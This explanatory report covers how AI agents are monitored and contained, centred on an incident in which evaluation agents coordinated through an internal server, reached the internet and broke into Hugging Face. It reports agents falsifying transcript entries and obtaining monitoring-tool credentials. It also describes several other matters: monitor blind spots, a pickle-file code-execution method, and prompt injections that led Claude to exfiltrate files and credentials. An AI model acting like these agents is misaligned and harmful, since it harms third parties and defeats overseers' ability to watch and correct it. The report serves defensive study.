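The first three signals came before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

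On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert led responders to discover that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. Their investigation was largely correct, but they may have treated the alert as a "benign trigger" because ExploitGym asks agents to hack.

OpenAI responded more vigorously on 5 July. It rebuilt the server, removed a password that many agents had shared and blocked the route they had used. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and could still probe the server.

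The alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. At first nobody saw a connection between the two. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that the name of OpenAI's server had appeared in its own investigation.

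Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents found and stopped the intrusion, according to OpenAI's first account, reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Willison noted that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible.

The size of the attack may explain why Hugging Face noticed it while two of the organisations that Claude attacked noticed nothing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. Each of Claude's runs involved only one agent. The research centre in Illinois found noisy intruders much easier to detect than quiet ones.

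The Decoder reported that OpenAI took a week or more after the first problematic behaviour to realise what was happening. The delay was about eight weeks if counted from the day staff first saw agents misusing the message board.

### What the companies changed

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every task in which a model has tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

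That last rule is probably the most useful change. In June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, work stops after a severe alert unless staff can show that the alert is false. More detection alone would not have changed the June decision, because the responders already had the important facts.

The rule will also interrupt legitimate experiments, and researchers in a hurry may be tempted to call an alert false. Anthropic has had a similar problem with the environments it uses to train models. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers had a heavy workload, as by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. During a month-long freeze, it flagged more than 10% of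 those in use. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

If notification and the decision each take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the finding. An hour's delay would have been short enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines. It would have been too long for the PyPI package, which ran on 15 systems in about an hour, unless the monitor had sent an alert before the upload.

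OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how much the agents did beforehand. But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what the attack looked like. The claim is also hard to judge without the monitor's false positive rate, because a monitor that pages staff twenty times a day would also have paged them before the breach.

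Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also added a live check that ends a run and alerts a person when a model tries to leave its test environment (see the next section). Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now monitor their runs continuously.

Anthropic then tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the incidents. They caught all except the one involving Mythos 5, whose behaviour had concerned the company most. A model's stated reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer.

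### What automated reading costs and gets wrong

The best account of automated review in practice comes from outside investigators. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

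The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long. A million tokens (words or parts of words) is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were only a million tokens long, reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. The team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which also covered experiments, so the reading cost at most about $310 per transcript. That is far less than 50 hours of an expert's time would cost, but still expensive for routine use. A company with millions of transcripts would need a cheap first filter like Anthropic's.

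The AI agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust.

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they also say an investigation like theirs would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Most of these transcripts would realistically have gone unread if the AI, though unreliable, had not read them.

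A model that reads an agent's transcripts may also have the same faults as the agent. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have detected a lie. Anthropic likewise used Claude to review Claude's transcripts. Developers could have another company's model read part of the same material and check where the two models disagree.

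Even a good automated reader can create a lot of work for people. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,500 hours of work. A large company could manage that for a single investigation, but not every week.

METR's independent investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the alarms in May, June and July comes from OpenAI's own report. In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for a broader investigation. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR staff. The first term is eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it.

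### Gaps in the records

Automated reading can't recover information the software did not save. The transcripts from OpenAI included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct the action times to work out which agent did what first. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because its container (the isolated environment it worked in) had restarted.

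As at Anthropic, the first selection of transcripts was too narrow. OpenAI chose about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search for transcripts of agents that had used the main message board and found 1,196.

Agents can also interfere with the record. Wijk and colleagues estimate that just over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Axios reported that the agents also gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A log is much more trustworthy if the agent can't reach the system that writes or stores it.

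Many of OpenAI's agents shared a password, which probably also made the record harder to use. If a hundred agents log in with the same credentials, the login record can't show which one created a new account. Separate credentials for each agent would fix this and also let staff cut off one agent without stopping the others.

Monitoring can also fail without anybody noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report for February to July 2026 that a gap in one of its classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Classifiers automatically check a model's inputs and outputs, and this gap concerned chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists another disclosure from the same document, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A developer can guard against such gaps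 by regularly sending the monitor a harmless test case that it should flag. OpenAI says it is adding automated tests of this kind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have far more money and expertise than most companies that use agents, but an ordinary company has fewer transcripts to read. A model could read every transcript from a few hundred runs a week at modest cost, provided they were much shorter than OpenAI's. The product has to save those transcripts, however, and the NSA found that many MCP implementations log little or nothing. A company that uses one of these can't do what Anthropic did in July, when it searched its old records after a competitor announced a problem.

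## What changes when the hazard is removed or blocked instead?

Removing or blocking a hazard can prevent harm even when nobody reads a warning, a prompt or a log. A changed default setting in the machine-learning library PyTorch stops model files from running hidden code unless a developer allows it. A sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, and an automated check in the same product blocked 83% to 94% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's first tests. All three measures still miss some dangers and interfere with some legitimate work.

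| Measure | Example | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | PyTorch's torch.load | Code hidden in model files | Some models no longer load |
| Isolation | Claude Code's sandbox | Writes and connections outside set limits | Setup, and tools that fail inside it |
| Automated check | Claude Code's auto mode | Actions that a model judges dangerous | Some harmless actions blocked |

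### A safe default for model files

PyTorch loads saved models with a function called torch.load. Until January 2025, this function by default put no restrictions on files in pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to almost any function. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe a simple attack:

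1. The file contains the name of a function that runs shell commands, and the loader imports that function.
2. The file supplies the text of a command.
3. The next instruction calls the function with that text, and the command runs.

All of this happens while the model is loading, before the developer has used it. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited a case in which a ByteDance intern attacked the company's model training by hiding code in saved models.

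*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch has offered a safer loading mode, "weights_only", since November 2022. In this mode, the loader can import only a short list of functions and classes, mainly those it needs to rebuild tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model), so the attack fails at the first step. PyTorch made this mode the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January (PyTorch, 2025), and had warned developers about the change since version 2.4.

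Most popular models should still load. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (collections of model files) on Hugging Face that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the safer mode forbids. For the other 85%, the new default blocks the attack even if the developer doesn't know the attack exists.

The 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month, so the change could still disrupt a lot of work. The safer mode rejects files that contain a whole model object, and it may reject arrays from NumPy, a common numerical library. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows the resulting error message, which gives developers two options to use only if they trust the source. They can approve the particular functions or turn the safer mode off, which "will likely succeed".

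This message is better than the old warning because it appears only when a file needs something unusual, and the file stays blocked until the developer acts. But developers can turn the mode off with one word, while approving a function safely requires finding out what it does. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the mode off for everyone who loads a model through flair. One of flair's English models has been downloaded more than a million times. People who load it through flair never see the error message and depend on Hugging Face's scanner or their own judgement.

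#### Flaws in the safer mode

The safer mode had flaws too. In April 2025, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, reported that attackers could run code despite the safer mode in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that developers chose this mode because PyTorch's own documentation treated it as safe. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6. In January 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) reported another flaw, which let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.

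These flaws are serious, but an attacker has to find one and use it before developers install the fix, whereas any malicious pickle file worked under the old default.

Fixes and new defaults protect only people who upgrade. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable to the second flaw. One of those packages is version 1.13.1, which is also too old to have the safer default.

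Pickle files will stay in use for years. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. New projects probably use the format much less, but the two figures don't show how far its use has fallen overall, because people keep downloading old files.

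### A sandbox for an agent's commands

PyTorch could restrict torch.load because most model files need only a few functions. An agent's shell commands are far more varied, so allowing only a list of safe ones would block much of its work. A sandbox instead limits what any command can affect.

In Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system enforces two limits on shell commands. A command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. It can connect to the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list of approved domains. The same limits apply to every program the command starts, including whatever a line such as "python3 setup.py" runs.

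Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. A hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys if it had open network access, or escape the sandbox and then reach the network if it had open file access. By default, commands can still read files outside the project, so protecting secrets depends largely on the network limit.

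Because the sandbox limits what commands can affect, Claude Code can run most of them without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. A user who would have seen 50 prompts would see about eight, well below the number at which Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. But the 84% is a reduction in prompts, not in harm, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured the reduction.

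#### What isolation costs

The sandbox is off by default and doesn't run directly on Windows. Linux users may need to install two packages first. After that, some common tools fail inside it, according to Anthropic's documentation:

- Docker, which runs programs in containers, is incompatible with it.
- Most database programs can't connect, even to an approved address.
- On a Mac, the version-control tool Git can't reach a server over SSH, a common type of secure connection.
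- On Linux, a command can't connect directly to a test server running on the same computer.

Users can exempt a tool from the sandbox to solve a practical problem, but its commands then run with the user's full access, which restores part of the hazard. If the exemption covers a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and run it outside the sandbox.

Two other defaults weaken the sandbox. If it can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it, much as OpenAI's guardrail library continues when a check fails to run. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the user or an automated check reviews the retry, but in bypass mode it runs without review. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

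Isolation can also make detection harder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

#### Leaks through approved connections

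A sandbox can't stop harm done through access it allows. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy approved that address. An outside researcher showed how an attacker could exploit this. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had worked perfectly and the data was still exfiltrated.

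Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers that don't carry the session's own credential. The same problem could arise with other approved addresses. For example, a developer who allows all of github.com so that the agent can download code may also have allowed it to publish that code there.

### An automated check in two stages

Claude Code's auto mode leaves the agent's access in place and checks each action individually. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while runs without a user present still started in manual mode.

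Many actions never reach the check. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files, and also edit files in the project folder, where version control can usually restore them. Shell commands, web requests and actions through outside tools go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them:

1. A fast filter answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter blocks the action, the model considers the same information again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

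The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent is attempting. Anthropic withholds from it the files and web pages the agent has read, because they could contain a prompt injection aimed at the classifier. A separate program scans that material and adds a warning for the agent when it finds something suspicious. This part of auto mode relies on a warning, which helps only if the agent heeds it.

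Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before releasing it in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code on a shared server.

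The second stage makes the check usable by reducing false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would block 850, while the full check would block only 40. But the full check also misses about 10 more of every 100 overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

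The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the classifier missed about nine (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

Most of the classifier's blocks could still be mistakes. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, it would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones, so only one block in six would be correct. Similar odds give people a good reason to ignore alarms. A mistaken block does much less harm, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

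#### The later attacks

By August, Anthropic had tested the check against deliberate attacks. It hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the user's project. The miss rate then fell to 7%.

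That 7% is slightly too low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the old check had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old check had caught. If the old check had missed 12% of these attacks too, the improved one would have missed about 8%. The improvement therefore seems real, and it carried over to new attacks.

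A test of prompt injection is less informative about auto mode. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But in bypass mode, which skips the check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

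The same test gives better evidence from OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automated review, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic paid for the test, but it had little reason to exaggerate how well a competitor's check worked. OpenAI has since updated its review system.

### Did auto mode reduce serious harm in real use?

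Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if its severity was graded 7 or higher, and auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

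But users chose the mode themselves rather than being assigned one at random. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each of the agent's actions by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval works as well as auto mode, because those are the sessions in which an agent can reach a live database.

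The comparison also leaves out sessions that Anthropic's safety system didn't flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At the rates above (6.3% and 2.4%), 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would look worse overall if the system flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often (6.3 ÷ 2.4). This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer, giving the system more to flag. Vorwerck, who works for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

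The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence for auto mode because people and the check judged the same commands. To measure harm in real use, Anthropic could randomly assign a mode to willing users and count the harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

### What if users want the hazardous feature?

Some hazards can't be removed completely without removing a feature people use the product for. A coding agent has to run commands to test its own code, and starting local programs is the purpose of MCP's STDIO feature, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with OX Security.

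Often only a few users need the dangerous part of a feature. Most people who call torch.load want a model's weights, so PyTorch could block everything else by default and let users who need more opt out. PyTorch was less strict with a related function, torch.hub.load, because its purpose is to download code from a repository and run it. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, version 2.10 only showed a warning by default, while version 2.11 asks for confirmation if the repository isn't on a trusted list. This prompt has the usual weaknesses, but developers who mostly use trusted repositories will rarely see it.

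Toolmakers can also fit the limits to the task. PickleBall, a system built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions such a model should need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. PyTorch's safer mode, which uses the same list of allowed functions for every model, loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

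PickleBall still refused 51 harmless models. Of these, 36 belonged to YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, some of which need functions that an attacker could also use. A list of function names can't separate harmless uses of a function from malicious ones, so Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines how a file uses each function. It detected all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. With so few malicious models tested, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and attackers who study the scanner may find ways around it.

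### Do people switch the protection off?

If a protection blocks too much, people will turn it off, as flair's developers did. This is the best practical argument against strict defaults and a good reason to keep false positives low. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to check uploaded models, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in a test by Qin and colleagues.

But people also switch off manual approval. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. For those users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was no protection. The Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode for live systems told Vorwerck that he prefers it to bypass mode because it offers some protection, and that it is much faster than answering prompts. About 10% of Gusto's sessions included at least one block. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article,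 so they are probably more satisfied than average.

A blocking measure can prevent more harm than prompts even if many users turn it off. In the experiment with testers, the automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people rejected 13.6%. If a share d of users turned the check off and had no other protection, it would still stop a share 0.89(1 − d) of all dangerous commands. About 85% of users would have to turn it off before that share fell to 13.6%. This assumes that the people who turn it off face the same dangers as everyone else. If they do the riskiest work, fewer of them would need to turn it off to cancel the benefit.

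Organisations can also limit who may turn a protection off. An administrator can require Claude Code's sandbox for every developer, and a PyTorch setting can force the safer mode even when a program's code would disable it. The PyTorch setting would stop flair from loading some of its models, so a company would have to decide whether it needs those models.

### Does protection make people overconfident?

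People feel safer when software appears to protect them. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, practitioners rated their comfort loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with "safe_mode" off and 7.8 with it on. For PyTorch's "weights_only" setting, the rating rose from 5.9 to 7.0. Almost three-quarters of them also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its files.

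Some of that confidence was misplaced. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras ignored "safe_mode" without warning when it loaded models in an older file format, so a developer could turn the setting on and still run an attacker's code. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat the setting as a security boundary and that "safe_mode" was "maybe a poor name". Keras's developers later fixed the problem.

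The survey measured comfort, not behaviour, so it doesn't show that people load more dangerous models when they feel protected. Even if they do, a strong protection can leave them better off. If it blocks a share b of attacks and people expose themselves to k times as many, the risk changes by a factor of

k(1 − b)

and rises only if k is greater than 1/(1 − b). With a protection that blocks 83% of attacks, people would have to take almost six times as many risks to end up worse off. With one that blocks nothing, as with Keras's older files, any extra risk-taking makes things worse. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when a protection doesn't work or doesn't cover what the user thinks it covers.

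Claude Code's sandbox could mislead people in this second way, because users who turn it on may easily assume that it contains the whole agent. It covers shell commands, but the agent's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local MCP servers. To contain the whole agent, users have to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

### Combining a sandbox with a check

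A sandbox and an automated check can each stop attacks that the other misses because they fail for different reasons. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step told it to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's checks on the model depend on what the user asked for, and here the colleague had unknowingly asked for the theft. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the outside address, would have stopped the theft regardless of the prompt.

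Conversely, a sandbox lets an agent delete the files it was supposed to repair, because they are in the project folder, but a check may detect that the user never asked for the deletion. Neither measure reliably stops a harmful action that stays within the sandbox's limits and seems to match the user's request.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer of protection inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one", yet Claude Code now starts with auto mode on and the sandbox off. This is understandable because the sandbox needs upkeep and some tools don't work with it. But a user who accepts both defaults has a check that sometimes misses dangerous commands and no firm limit on what those commands can reach.

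## Do safety standards and the law count warnings and logs as risk reduction?

International safety standards count warnings as risk reduction, but only for risks that remain after safer design and guards. One European edition of the medical device standard did not count them as risk reduction. The EU's AI Act treats logging and monitoring as separate duties, and neither will apply before December 2027. Under product liability law in the EU and much of the United States, a maker cannot excuse an unsafe design by warning about it.

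### Machines and medical devices

ISO 12100, the main international standard for machine design, puts safe design first, then guards, then information about the remaining risks, as in the first section. Its definition of a protective measure includes all three, so information counts as risk reduction, but a designer who could have fitted a guard can't use a sign instead.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, lists risk controls in a similar order, ending with "information for safety". It also requires manufacturers to verify that their measures work. For a warning, that could mean testing whether nurses notice and follow it.

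#### The 2012 dispute

In 2012 Europe's standards bodies published an edition with the same main text as the international standard but new annexes on where it departed from EU law. One annex in BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971* (2012), the British publication of that edition, lists seven departures from the EU's Medical Devices Directive. The last concerns information for users:

1. The standard defines residual risk as the risk that remains after control measures, and it treats information as one of those measures.
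2. The directive required manufacturers to inform users about residual risks.
3. Information about a risk that remains after all control measures can't itself be one of them.
4. Manufacturers therefore "shall not attribute any additional risk reduction to the information given to the users".

The certification company LRQA explained that, in practice, a manufacturer should not lower a risk score if the only additional control is a label or a warning in the instructions. Suppose a device would injure 100 people a year, a guard reduces that to 40, and the manufacturer expects a warning to prevent 10 of those. The residual risk is then 30 injuries a year under the international text and 40 under the European annex.

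The argument is based on the directive's wording, not on evidence about what users do. Telling people about a remaining risk can change their behaviour, as it did with the browser warnings. Parts of the annex are also hard to reconcile. Its fifth point requires manufacturers to use all three kinds of control unless an additional one would not improve safety, but a warning that doesn't reduce risk can hardly improve safety.

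Giving warnings no credit for reducing risk was more sensible as a bookkeeping rule. Manufacturers rarely know in advance how many users will heed a warning, and they have a reason to guess high. The rule removes the temptation to replace a guard with a label.

Another of the seven points required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", without considering cost. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), which represents organisations that certify devices, warned that a strict reading left manufacturers unsure when they had reduced risks enough and might restrict patients' access to affordable devices.

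#### What later rules say

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced the directive and removed most of the basis for the dispute. It lists safe design, protection measures (including alarms) and information for safety in an explicit order of priority, and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of residual risks. Information for safety can therefore be a control measure, and the third step of the 2012 argument no longer follows. The regulation also limits "as far as possible" to reductions that don't worsen the balance of benefits and risks.

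The standard changed in the same way. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that Europe first adopted the 2019 edition without such annexes, and that a later amendment left its technical content unchanged. A manufacturer may now count a warning as risk reduction, but only as the last measure and with evidence that it works.

### Design comes first in the AI Act

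The AI Act's main rules on risk cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Most coding agents and guardrail libraries fall into neither category unless a company builds them into such a system.

Article 9(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to make sure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must ensure three things:

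- It eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, in so far as this is technically feasible.
- Where appropriate, it adds mitigation and control measures for risks that it can't eliminate.
- It gives deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

Unlike the Medical Device Regulation, Article 9(5) does not call its list an order of priority. But the second item covers only risks that the provider can't eliminate, so a provider can't go straight to mitigation because it is cheaper. The Act has no equivalent of the 2012 rule on information. Article 9(3) limits the provider's duties to risks that it can reasonably address through design, development or adequate technical information, which implies that information can address some risks.

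The "technically feasible" test is demanding for a guardrail that already has a blocking mode. The provider could hardly argue that blocking was impossible, though it could argue that blocking would stop too much legitimate use. The test is harder to apply to a feature that users need, such as an agent's shell tool.

Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. It doesn't expressly require them to test whether people heed a warning. A provider that relies on an approval prompt could test this by showing users fake dangerous commands, as Anthropic did.

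### Keeping a log and reading it

The Act divides work on logs and oversight between the provider and the deployer. Little of that work expressly involves reading a log, as the table shows.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Must somebody read the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | No |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Not expressly |
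| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system on the basis of its instructions | Probably, if the instructions call for it |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |

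A company could therefore meet both retention duties with logs that nobody opens. Article 19, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires only that the logs be kept. The hospital in the email trial would have met such a duty even for the employees it didn't email.

The monitoring duty requires more. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. But the deployer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so what it has to check depends largely on what the provider writes. If the instructions call for a weekly review of blocked and unblocked failures, the deployer has to do it, but if they mention only a dashboard,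 it can probably watch the dashboard without reviewing the log.

Article 26 also requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. If those instructions said to switch a guardrail from logging to blocking, deployers would have a legal duty to take appropriate measures to do so.

Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, and Article 9 requires them to use those data to look for new risks. This comes closer to a duty to learn from logs, but it doesn't require anyone to read an entry in time to stop the harm.

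Article 14 is relevant to approval prompts. The people who oversee a system must be able to override or stop it, and the provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A prompt with a "No" button lets people refuse, but it is much more doubtful that oversight is "effective" when they approve six in seven dangerous commands.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that deployers have evidence of oversight such as a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and an escalation route. It advises them that an organisational chart is not an oversight control. The same evidence would help show that somebody acts on the logs.

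Six months of logs is also too little to investigate the best-hidden intrusions, such as the BRICKSTORM break-ins. Companies may keep logs longer, but data protection law can limit how long if the logs contain personal data.

### Which AI duties apply now?

None of the articles in the table applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

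| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Already applies |
| Ban on certain sexual image generators (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 9, 12, 14, 19 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Companies must therefore support their staff's AI literacy before providers of high-risk systems have to design out hazards, which reverses the usual order. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also add corresponding AI requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

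The new ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, is the clearest current rule on prevention. If a system isn't intended to produce such images but foreseeably and reproducibly does, the provider may sell it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them and to correct misuse. The regulation's introduction lists filters, runtime guardrails and abuse detection as examples. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

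A generator that logged forbidden images but still delivered them would almost certainly fail this test. The log could still help the provider find and correct misuse, which is the other part of the duty.

### Product liability in the United States

Unlike safety regulation, which sets requirements companies must meet before they sell a product, product liability law determines who pays after a product causes harm. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of legal rules by the American Law Institute. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out must generally do so instead of giving a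 warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

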